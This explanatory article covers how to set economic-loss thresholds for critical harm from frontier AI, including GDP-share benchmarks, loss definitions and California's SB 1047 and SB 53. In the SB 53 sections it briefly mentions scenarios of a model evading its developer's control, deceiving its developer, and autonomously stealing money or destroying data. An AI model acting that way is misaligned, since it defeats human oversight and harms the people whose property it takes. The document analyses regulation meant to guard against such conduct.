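# Setting a threshold for economic loss as critical harm from advanced AI, and the 5% of GDP benchmark for national catastrophe

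## What an economic harm threshold is for

In rules for artificial intelligence (AI), critical harm is harm severe enough that lawmakers or companies place special duties on developers to prevent it. They usually define it by a number of deaths or serious injuries and by a sum of money. An economic harm threshold is that sum, the loss at which damage to property, firms or a whole economy counts as critical. The worry behind it is that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, could help criminals attack power grids or payment systems, or could do large-scale damage on their own if their developers lost control of them.

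People use the word "catastrophic" for losses of very different sizes. The lower limit is the smallest loss that counts as critical harm. A national catastrophe is a far larger harm that strains a whole country's economy or state. Some rule-makers use a fixed sum, as American state legislators did when they chose $1 billion. Others prefer a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. One proposed threshold for a national catastrophe is 5% of GDP.

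### Joining severity to probability

A sum of money is little use as a limit on AI systems unless it is paired with a probability. A rule against systems that "could" cause a $1 billion loss would forbid nearly all of them, since someone can always construct a chain of events that ends in such a loss. People want to limit risk, which is the combination of a harm's severity and its likelihood. A risk threshold does this by capping the probability of a harm of a stated size.

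Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer to write the cap as less than an X% chance per year of $Y million in economic damage. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, offer a version that isolates one system's contribution, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They want that rise measured in absolute terms because the same percentage increase means many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks.

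If a threshold has only one pair of loss and probability, a regulator can approve a system with a higher expected loss than one it rejects. In an invented example, a regulator allows at most a 1% chance a year of a loss above $10 billion. A system with a 0.5% chance of causing a $50 billion loss passes, while a system with a 2% chance of causing an $11 billion loss fails, although its expected loss is $220 million a year and the first system's is $250 million. The regulator can fix this by setting several pairs, with the permitted probability falling as the loss grows. Adding a cap of 0.1% on losses above $40 billion, for example, would exclude the first system. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators in other industries commonly use several pairs for deaths, often as a line on a graph of frequency against number killed.

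The probability also depends on which accidents the cap covers, over what period, and for how many developers. A cap on one kind of accident has to be stricter than a cap on all of them. American space regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that discussion tends to focus on individual companies, while society bears the risk from all of them at once. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance a year of causing some loss, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 9.6% a year.

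A rule-maker who borrows the probability for a harm threshold from an older industry has to choose which industry to follow, because their limits differ widely for accidents that kill many people. Some limits are very precise. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

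### Three uses of the figure

Rule-makers ask an economic figure to do three different jobs, and there is no good reason to expect one number to suit them all.

One use of an economic harm threshold is to decide which risks a developer must assess. It filters scenarios by the size of the loss, before anyone has estimated how probable they are. Setting it too low wastes analysts' time, but setting it too high leaves serious risks unexamined, which seems worse and argues for a fairly modest sum. The threshold also needs some test of likelihood, because otherwise the list of scenarios would be endless. Campos and colleagues propose a demanding test, under which a developer may leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model in question.

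A threshold for incident reporting doesn't need to account for probability, because the loss has already happened. It needs to be low enough to produce information and simple enough for someone to apply within days, while the full cost is still unclear. Koessler and colleagues want regulators and companies to collect data on near misses and small-scale harm because there was so little incident data for estimating risk when they wrote. Caputo and colleagues argue that cyberattacks will probably cause minor harms before major ones, since attackers will exploit easy weaknesses in poorly defended systems first, and that reports of those attacks would help analysts model what comes next. Neither paper proposes a dollar figure for reports, but a reporting limit equal to the mark for a national catastrophe would be too high for people to learn from small losses before large ones arrive.

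The hardest task is deciding when a risk is intolerable, so that a company must hold back a model or stop developing it. For this purpose, the sum must have a probability attached. Caputo and colleagues give the example that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable, while a 5% chance of the same harm might not be. Without a probability, a low sum would halt work over losses that a large firm's insurers routinely absorb.

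*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, includes economic loss in its definition of intolerable risk. It separates a "critical" level of risk from the intolerable level above it, and advises developers to act when there is a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin before the harm becomes severe. It also states that a threshold can be too low, and that a rise in risk that evaluators can barely detect should prompt more testing but should not count as intolerable.

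Koessler and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a trade-off between harms, benefits and the cost of safety measures, whereas Raman and colleagues hold that intolerable risks are absolute and that no benefit could justify neglecting reasonable efforts to avoid them. This disagreement matters more for money than for most other harms, because economic losses and gains are measured in the same unit. The absolute view is a familiar moral position on deaths, but it is hard to see why a 1% chance of losing $2 billion should be beyond any trade-off if the system reliably produces $50 billion. The view is more plausible when a loss is so large, relative to the country that suffers it, that later gains elsewhere would not make up for it. That is a reason to place the intolerable level well above the lower limit for critical harm.

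### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Few companies or regulators make decisions about AI by comparing a forecast loss with a permitted one. They use two proxies instead, and the standard account of how these relate to risk comes from Koessler and colleagues (June 2024).

A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since rescinded, required reporting above 10^26. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

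A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon, that means the developer must add safeguards or stop. Capabilities are more directly related to harm than compute is, and testers can measure them with some confidence. But a capability causes harm only when someone with the means and the will uses it against a target that lacks defences. Companies that consider only what a model might do, and not how likely the damage is, can set limits that are too strict.

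A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, but its major weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such estimates: data are scarce, the events are rare but have enormous consequences, people poorly understand why AI systems fail, and companies have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that their main use for now is to help set capability thresholds.

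An economic figure would enter that process at the start, when a regulator sets a loss and a maximum probability for it. Analysts then build a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to the loss, and work back to the level of ability at which the probability would exceed the cap. For one such step, Campos and colleagues suggest that a structured survey of experts could identify which cybersecurity task a model would have to perform before the probability of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. That task becomes a test, and if the model passes it, the developer must either show that its safeguards bring the risk back under the cap or pause development.

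Stating the threshold in dollars provides a common unit, although every link in this chain rests on judgement and the result is not precise. Without a common unit, a company can set its limits for cyberattacks and autonomous systems at very different levels of expected damage without anyone noticing. Raman and colleagues recommend using several kinds of measure together and aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, but their table of recommended limits contains no sum of money. The table covers eight categories of risk, including cyber operations and socioeconomic disruption.

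### Who should set the figure, and how many

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's expert network, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 of them rated proposals for who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Leaving the decision to AI companies alone scored −1.43, the lowest score in the survey. Leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42, and giving it to panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08.

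The experts also rejected a single risk threshold for everything unacceptable (−0.67). They agreed that different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, should have separate risk thresholds (1.22), and that different kinds of threshold should use different metrics (1.13). They were less clear on how many tiers there should be, with two tiers scoring 0.02 and more than two scoring 0.50. The average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release.

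These are averages from a self-selected group, and Schuett and colleagues concede that their questionnaire may have implied that thresholds are desirable, since they never asked respondents whether they are. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote both the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, which supplies the survey's definition of a threshold, and the Oxford memo on risk tiers. The survey results are therefore weak evidence that the framework is right, but better evidence that experts do not trust companies to choose the numbers alone. Campos and colleagues share that view and say that, in principle, regulators should choose them through democratic processes.

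Raman and colleagues add that countries differ in their tolerance for risk, and that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford may be catastrophic elsewhere.

### The scale of the sums

The table shows how far apart the same percentages lie in economies of different size.

| Economy | Yearly GDP | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $126.3 trillion | $126.3 billion | $1.26 trillion | $6.31 trillion |
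| United States | $31.8 trillion | $31.8 billion | $318 billion | $1.59 trillion |
| Mid-sized economy (illustrative) | $500 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Small island state (illustrative) | $1 billion | $1 million | $10 million | $50 million |

The world figure is the 2026 projection, at market exchange rates, from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026). The American figure, also for 2026, comes from the October 2025 edition, as reported in Voronoi's chart *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which gives it as "over" $31.8 trillion. The last two rows use round numbers instead of any particular country's GDP, and the percentages are calculated from the GDP figures.

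The same dollar loss is much more serious for some of these countries than for others. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of American GDP but the entire yearly output of the island state in the last row. The United States would survive a loss of 0.1% of its GDP without much difficulty, but the same sum is more than 5% of the mid-sized economy's GDP.

Anyone choosing a figure should therefore first decide what it is for, because incident reporting needs a lower limit than intolerable risk does. They should then define loss, since $1 billion of stolen or ruined assets is not the same as $1 billion of output that firms never produced. They can choose sensibly between dollars and a share of GDP, and ask what share would amount to a national catastrophe, only once they have settled both questions. They should check the answer against the number of deaths that the same rule treats as critical,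 in case the two imply very different values for a life. They should set the lower limit last, because it depends on all the earlier choices.

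## Deciding what counts as loss

The OECD's *Understanding the economic and fiscal impacts of disasters* estimates that Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans and the Gulf coast in 2005, caused economic losses of $96 billion to $108 billion (it gives no price year) but reduced US GDP by only 0.1%. The first figure is mainly the cost of ruined property, while the second is the production that the country as a whole lost. If both measured the same loss, US GDP would have to have been about $100 trillion, more than three times what it is today.

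Katrina's losses were far below 5% of GDP on either measure, but in a smaller economy the choice of measure could decide whether an event counted as a national catastrophe. Anyone who writes a loss figure into a rule has to say whether it covers assets or output and whether rebuilding reduces it. They also have to estimate what would have happened without the event and decide how many years to count.

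### Ruined assets and lost output

Economists distinguish a stock, which exists at a point in time, from a flow, which builds up over a period. A power station is a stock, and the electricity it generates in a year is a flow. Direct loss is mostly a fall in stocks. It consists of the assets destroyed, stolen or disabled, plus the cost of response and repair. Output loss is a fall in a flow, the goods and services that firms would have produced without the event. The OECD calls these "damage" and "losses", and values damage at the cost of replacing the assets to their previous standard.

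The value of destroyed property and the income lost with it can sometimes be added together. Suppose a fire destroys a factory worth $100 million that earns $8 million a year. If the owner takes a year to rebuild it, the loss is $108 million, the cost of the building plus a year's earnings. If the owner never rebuilds, the loss is $100 million, because the factory's price already reflected everything it was going to earn. Adding those future earnings to the price would count the same loss twice.

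A direct loss stated as a share of GDP is also easy to misread, because it compares damage to assets built up over decades with a single year's production. The OECD puts damage and losses together at around 18% of GDP for Chile's 2010 earthquake and about 20% for New Zealand's Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. The New Zealand figure does not mean that the country went without a fifth of a year's output. Such percentages can also be wrong. The same chapter gives the $1.2 billion loss from Peru's Pisco earthquake of 2007 as 0.001% of GDP, which would make Peru's economy about as large as the world's.

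The United Nations counts only direct loss in its main indicator of disaster losses. According to GSA's *Indicator 1.5.2*, the American government's page on that indicator, the UN's disaster-reduction office left out interrupted production because no universally standardised method existed for measuring it. Physical damage is easier to measure because people often assess it soon after the event for insurance claims.

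Counting only direct loss makes sense for earthquakes but is a poor choice for AI. The UN office says it generally does not expect biological disasters to damage facilities, so a pandemic could close half the world's businesses and produce almost no direct loss. The same is true of an attack that shuts down a payment system without breaking any equipment. In both cases, a count of direct loss would miss most of the cost.

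### Why GDP can rise after a disaster

GDP includes the work of clearing debris and rebuilding houses after a disaster, but it does not subtract the value of the houses destroyed. Suppose a storm destroys $10 billion of houses and stops $2 billion of production, and builders who would otherwise have been idle do $5 billion of repairs before the year ends. GDP is $3 billion higher than it would have been without the storm, even though people have spent money and labour to get back only part of what they had.

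Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, treats this as a case of the broken window fallacy, which Frédéric Bastiat described in 1850. Tol notes that rebuilding can act as a stimulus in a recession, when workers and machines are idle, but in a boom it may raise prices instead of output. New buildings and machines are often better than those they replace, though their owners would eventually have replaced them. Tol would rather use net domestic product, which accounts for destroyed capital, but the data are limited.

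A rule-maker should not let rebuilding cancel a loss, because a country could then keep an event from counting as a catastrophe by repairing the damage quickly. Catch-up production, however, can offset a loss. If a car plant closes for a week and makes the missing cars in extra shifts the following month, customers still get their cars, and the lasting loss is little more than the overtime. Insurance payments should not reduce the total, since they only move the loss from the victim to the insurer, unless the insurer is abroad and the payment reduces the country's own loss.

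### The expected path and GDP@Risk

Measuring output loss requires an estimate of what GDP would have been without the event. Comparing GDP with the previous year's is not enough. If an economy of $500 billion was on course for $515 billion and reaches only $505 billion, output has grown by $5 billion but the loss is $10 billion. Each percentage point of assumed growth changes that loss by $5 billion, so a forecast made before the event is safer.

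This is a particular problem for AI, because people disagree so much about how far it will raise growth. If the forecast for output includes a large boost from AI, a regulator who pauses a model's deployment could appear to cause an enormous loss. A rule-maker can avoid this by using a forecast that leaves out gains from the system under review.

Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies developed a standard measure of output loss, GDP@Risk. Kelly, in *Catastronomics*, a seminar presentation from the centre, defines it as the cumulative loss of global GDP over the first five years of a crisis, relative to what forecasters expected. If E is the expected GDP in each year and A is GDP after the event, the formula is:

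GDP@Risk = (E₀ − A₀) + (E₁ − A₁) + (E₂ − A₂) + (E₃ − A₃) + (E₄ − A₄)

The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Cambridge Global Risk Index 2018 Methodology* (2018) gives a simple way to estimate this for a city. The analyst starts with a percentage shock to GDP in the year of the event, then assumes that the city recovers some fraction of the lost ground in each of the next four years:

Loss₀ = GDP₀ × Shock₀

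Total loss = Loss₀ + the sum, for years 1 to 4, of Loss₀ × (1 − Recoveryₜ)

Share of GDP = Total loss ÷ (GDP₀ + GDP₁ + GDP₂ + GDP₃ + GDP₄)

GDP@Risk is attractive because it puts very different events on one scale. Daniel Ralph, the centre's academic director, told the University of Cambridge that it lets one compare costly, disruptive market collapses with deadly natural catastrophes. For events with a 1% chance of happening in a year, Kelly gives global losses of $16.8 trillion for a geopolitical conflict, $6.8 trillion for a pandemic and $2.9 trillion for a cyber catastrophe. He puts the financial crisis of 2007 to 2012 at $18.1 trillion, a figure that depends heavily on how much of the pre-crisis growth one thinks could have continued.

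The measure has two weaknesses for setting a threshold. The Cambridge researchers compare each event with a path on which none of their 22 kinds of threat occurs, so their baseline is more optimistic than any realistic average. They also stop counting losses after five years, although they acknowledge that some places never recover fully. Researchers disagree about whether disasters usually leave such lasting losses, and that separate dispute affects the choice of 5%.

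### An invented outage under four definitions

The same event can fall on either side of 5% of GDP depending on how loss is defined. In the $500 billion economy from the earlier table, 5% is $25 billion. For simplicity, this example assumes that the economy was not going to grow. Attackers use an AI system to disable the power grid across half the economy for a month. They destroy equipment, and the replacements and emergency response cost $8 billion. Firms lose $27 billion of production in the first year, even after working overtime to catch up. Repair work adds $7 billion to GDP, so GDP that year is $20 billion lower than expected.

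Output then takes time to recover, because some firms have closed and others have lost their customers. Tol gives the example of banana growers, whose buyers may sign multi-year contracts elsewhere after a hurricane. If output falls short by $20 billion in the first year, and the economy has made up 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% of that shortfall in the next four years, the remaining shortfalls are $10 billion, $5 billion, $2 billion and zero, for a five-year total of $37 billion.

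| Definition | Loss | Share of GDP | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss, against one year's GDP | $8 billion | 1.6% | No |
| Output loss in the first year, after adding repair work | $20 billion | 4.0% | No |
| Output loss over five years, against one year's GDP | $37 billion | 7.4% | Yes |
| Output loss over five years, against five years' GDP | $37 billion | 1.5% | No |

Only one of these definitions makes the outage a national catastrophe, but small changes to the others would too. Leaving out the repair work raises the first-year output loss to $27 billion, or 5.4% of GDP. Adding the direct loss to the first-year shortfall, roughly as the OECD does with damage and losses for Chile and New Zealand, gives a total of $28 billion, or 5.6%.

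To count as catastrophic, a cyberattack on the American grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, according to *Threat Modeling*, a research page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). This hypothetical outage would be some 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Confusion over the denominator already arises in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Cambridge Judge Business School reported a mid-range GDP@Risk of $26.8 trillion, or 5.3% of five-year GDP. That is about 26% of an average year's GDP. The insurance market Lloyd's describes a global stagnation scenario in which North America loses $1.6 trillion over five years, "equivalent to a 1.2% reduction in GDP". Since $1.6 trillion is 1.2% of about $133 trillion, Lloyd's seems to have divided by five years of output. The loss would be 6% of an average year's GDP.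 If a rule specifies only "5% of GDP", the threshold could vary fivefold depending on whether GDP is counted over one year or five. The simplest remedy is to state that the denominator is one year's GDP before the event.

### Stolen money

There is a good economic argument for leaving theft out of a loss figure, which is that theft moves money without destroying it. If criminals steal $30 billion from banks in the $500 billion economy, the victims lose a sum equal to 6% of GDP, but output need not fall unless the theft causes a bank to fail or people to stop spending.

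The case for counting theft as a loss is that the rule is meant to protect victims, so there is no reason to subtract the thief's gains from their losses. Thieves also use labour and equipment that could have produced something useful. When they work from abroad, the country as a whole becomes poorer, even if its output that year does not change.

In the GovAI report *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) count stolen and extorted money as a direct cost of cybercrime. This greatly affects their total, because direct losses to individuals make up about $200 billion of the roughly $500 billion they attribute to cybercrime each year. They note that victims tend to report a loss when it happens and may later get some of the money back. The FBI, for example, can freeze or recover roughly 70% of the funds in certain cases of business email fraud within the United States.

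It makes sense to count stolen money, minus what victims recover, towards the lower limit for critical harm. For a national catastrophe, it is better to leave stolen money out of the output figure and to report separately any that has left the country.

### Falling share prices

A fall in share prices is an appealing measure of loss because it can be observed within hours. It may also capture losses that are otherwise hard to value, such as damage to a firm's reputation or the theft of its designs. Some economists estimate these losses from abnormal returns, the part of a share-price movement that is not explained by the wider market.

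A share price is an estimate of future profits. If an attack costs a company $2 billion in future profits and its shares fall by $2 billion, the loss is $2 billion, not $4 billion. Share prices can also recover within weeks, and a victim's customers may move to a rival, whose shares then rise. Lukosiute and colleagues leave reputational damage and stolen intellectual property out of their total, partly because attributing a company's results to one event is statistically difficult.

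The objections to counting lost share value seem stronger. A rumour can cut a company's market value by billions, and an AI developer should not face a legal finding of critical harm because of one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, excludes lost equity value. Share prices are still useful as a rough check when the real cost is not yet clear.

### Wages lost to lawful automation

If AI systems take over a large share of paid work, lost wages could far exceed the cost of any cyberattack. Whether the employer acted lawfully makes little difference to a worker who cannot find another job. A rule that excluded lost wages could miss AI's largest economic effect on ordinary people.

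Lost wages are nevertheless a different kind of loss from the output lost in a blackout. Suppose firms replace workers who earned $1 billion a year with AI systems that cost $300 million a year, and produce the same amount as before. The workers lose $1 billion, owners and customers gain $700 million, and the suppliers of the AI systems receive the rest. Total output has not fallen, and it will rise if the workers find other jobs. It is lower only than it would have been if they had found those jobs sooner.

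If lost wages counted as loss, almost any successful labour-saving product, including accounting software, could cause critical harm under a $1 billion limit. Its developer could prevent that harm only by making the product worse at its job. Governments can address lost wages through taxes, benefits and retraining, which a safety rule for developers does not provide. Lawful automation should therefore stay outside the harm threshold, but governments need to track it separately. If an AI system crashes a payment network and firms then lay off workers, the resulting loss of output does belong in the total.

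### Spending on defence

Money that firms spend on protection is a real cost of crime, even if no attack succeeds. Tol makes the same point about dykes, which divert investment from productive uses and earn essentially no return. Lukosiute and colleagues add about $100 billion a year for defence to their total, using global cybersecurity spending as a proxy.

Defence spending is difficult to count because it reduces other losses. If firms respond to AI-assisted attacks by spending an extra $5 billion, and this prevents $20 billion of theft, a total that includes defence goes up by $5 billion even though the defence worked. Much of the spending would also have happened without AI. A long-run estimate of what crime costs society should include defence spending, but a threshold for a particular incident should include only the response to that incident. Even then, it is hard to separate repairs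 from improvements, since attacked companies often buy better software than they had before.

### Single incidents and shared causes

The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with an average loss of around $19,000. If criminals used one AI system to commit 100,000 frauds of that size, the losses would total $1.9 billion. That total would exceed a $1 billion limit if the rule added up losses with a common cause, but not if it treated each fraud as a separate incident.

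The argument for the single-incident rule is that it is easier to apply. A developer can investigate one blackout but cannot keep a running total of every fraud in the world that involved its model. A total without a time limit would also eventually exceed any fixed sum. But most of the damage may come from small crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues put the damage from the 2017 WannaCry worm, one of the best-known cyberattacks, at no more than about $10 billion, while cybercrime as a whole costs hundreds of billions every year.

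Disaster researchers have faced the same problem. The UN's disaster-reduction office recommends recording events of any size, because small, frequent ones cause an important share of losses and often go unnoticed. By contrast, according to a note on GSA's page, the American data count an event as a disaster only if property losses or insurance payouts exceed 0.1% of US GDP. At this year's projected GDP, that would exclude everything below $31.8 billion.

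A workable compromise is to treat losses as one incident when they come from the same attack, fault or campaign within a fixed period, such as a year. A worm that infects 100,000 companies would count as one incident, as would a coordinated series of frauds by one group. Frauds by unrelated criminals who use the same model would count separately. Their combined harm still matters, but it fits better under a separate yearly limit. European rules may already cover some of it. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest that the EU's code of practice, which names "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a systemic risk, could extend to many smaller attacks.

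### How much of the loss to attribute to AI

Criminals who use AI could often have done some of the same damage without it. Suppose an AI-assisted attack causes $3 billion of damage, and the attackers would have caused $2.5 billion with ordinary tools. The attack exceeds a $1 billion threshold if the rule counts the whole loss whenever AI made a material contribution, but not if it counts only the additional $500 million.

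The additional loss better measures what a developer could have prevented. One version of Koessler and colleagues' risk threshold follows this logic by isolating one system's contribution. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does too, subtracting the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. But nobody can observe what the attackers would have done otherwise. After an incident, investigators may be able to establish whether the attackers used a model and for what, so a test of material contribution is easier to enforce.

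A regulator also cannot settle the matter by watching whether cybercrime rises. An extra $1 billion of damage would increase the total estimated by Lukosiute and colleagues by only about 0.2%, and an extra $10 billion would increase it by about 2%. Their 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to show such increases directly, and suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussions of AI tools on criminal forums.

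### A baseline for cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues set out to put AI companies' differently worded thresholds on a common scale. For cyberattacks, they measure expected harm in dollars per year and use the $500 billion estimate from Lukosiute and colleagues as their baseline for harm without AI.

That estimate is among the more careful ones available. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, then built their own from figures for global security spending and two surveys scaled up to the world, a British one of businesses and an American one of individuals. Surveys avoid a large source of error because they reach victims who never report a crime. When the researchers instead started from the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, they got a worldwide total of about $630 billion assuming one victim in ten reports, and about $70 billion assuming nine in ten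 do.

Lukosiute and colleagues exclude business interruption, stolen intellectual property, reputational damage, deaths and harm to national security from the baseline because the available methods for estimating them rely more on subjective judgement. Excluding business interruption matters most here, since it would make up most of the cost of the hypothetical outage. The $500 billion figure is therefore a better guide to losses from fraud and extortion than to losses from attacks on infrastructure.

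Anterola and colleagues divide the baseline among ten kinds of attack, from simple phishing to operations by states. For each, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in harm per success, for a total of $80 billion. They say they chose these numbers to add up to $500 billion. The results for the most serious kinds of attack look too high, because they include six successful attacks on critical infrastructure every year at $3 billion each, and about one strategic attack a year that costs as much as the highest estimate for WannaCry.

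They then estimate how much harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. Their central figure is $67.9 billion a year, of which $49.65 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. This figure is gross because they assume that AI does nothing to help defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion, and if it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion.

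Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion in SB 53. They stress that the law's figure applies to property damage from a single incident, while theirs is a yearly sum over many crimes, most of them small. They use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point, but it is a poor one for a yearly total. In their calculation, a model that never completed a simulated attack on a corporate network would still add about $49.9 billion a year in losses, nearly three-quarters as much as Mythos Preview. A yearly limit would have to be far higher than $1 billion to distinguish the most dangerous models from the rest.

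## Fixed dollar thresholds in AI law and company policy

The $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident, and New York and Illinois have since adopted the same figure. All three states use it to define "catastrophic risk", but the term is misleading at a national scale because a loss of that size would barely affect the American economy. These laws therefore set a lower limit for critical harm, not a threshold for national catastrophe. Some AI companies have used similar language for losses hundreds of times larger.

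The effect of a dollar threshold in an AI law depends heavily on the wording around it. Two laws with the same figure can cover quite different events and require quite different things of developers.

### SB 1047 and $500 million

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a safety law for frontier AI. The bill would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or property damage above $500 million (Fortune, 2024). The state Assembly passed it in August 2024 by 41 votes to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

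In an early draft summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the $500 million threshold applied only to damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and, separately, to damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the test was "mass casualties", with no dollar amount. The draft also counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final bill instead covered harm that a model would "cause or materially enable", which puts less weight on what attackers could have done with other tools.

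California's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm and, from 2026, required them to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The $500 million threshold would therefore have helped to decide which risks were intolerable, and a low threshold is hardest to defend for that use. The bill didn't specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as "unreasonable", so a court might have had to decide whether a 1% chance of $500 million in damage was unreasonable for a model worth billions to its users.

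In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it should consider whether a system would operate in a high-risk setting. The quoted passages contain no complaint about the $500 million threshold, so the veto is not evidence that the sum was too low, although Wiener's next bill doubled it.

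### SB 53 and $1 billion

Newsom signed SB 53, a much narrower bill, on 29 September 2025. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute either to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to a single incident that destroys, damages or takes property worth over $1 billion in total.

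For either outcome to count, the incident must involve a model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

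The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A separate provision excludes falls in the value of equity.

Under this wording, stolen money should count as loss, because theft is a listed cause and the law covers the loss of intangible as well as tangible property. The whole loss counts if the model contributed materially, even if criminals could have done most of the damage without it.

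It is less clear whether the law covers lost output. If an autonomous attack stopped a country's card payments for a week, shops might lose $5 billion in sales without losing any property, so a developer could argue that the law did not apply. The law is also vague about probability, since a "foreseeable and material" risk could mean a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance.

### How the listed causes narrow the law

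An earlier draft had the same $1 billion threshold but covered more events. According to the July 2025 analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The casualty threshold was more than 100 people. By September, legislators had halved that number, which raised the implied sum per death from $10 million to $20 million. They had also removed the reference to schemes and restricted the cyberattacks to those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

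The hypothetical events in the table show how much this changed. The answers are interpretations of the three texts, and no court has tested them.

| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang follows a model's precise instructions to attack a power grid, causing $700 million of damage | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The same gang causes $3 billion of damage | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
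| A model acting alone steals $1.2 billion from one bank | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A model acting alone steals $10 million from each of 120 banks over several months | Probably covered | Covered | Doubtful |

The $3 billion attack on the grid is the most troubling case. One of the main worries about frontier AI is that it will help criminals attack infrastructure, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes such an attack if people direct it, however much it costs. Changing the $1 billion threshold would not bring the attack within the definition.

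This choice has a reasonable defence. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what society already faces. Criminal gangs attacked companies long before frontier AI, whereas a model attacking a power grid by itself would be new. But a model can also add a great deal of risk by making a human gang more capable, and the July draft would have covered that case.

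### Disclosure and reporting under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. (A large developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a figure unrelated to the $500 million of damage in SB 1047.) The law does not forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. The $1 billion therefore mainly determines which risks a company has to examine and write about, and a fairly modest sum suits that purpose.

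The $1 billion threshold is much less suited to incident reporting. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and the law recognises four kinds. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which for purely financial harm means a loss of more than $1 billion.

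If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys $900 million of data without hurting anyone, the developer has no duty to report it unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The July draft would have required a report, because it included any loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the later change as limiting reports to incidents that "actually result in harm", but destroying $900 million of data is surely harm. The rule will do little to help regulators learn from smaller losses before a larger one occurs.

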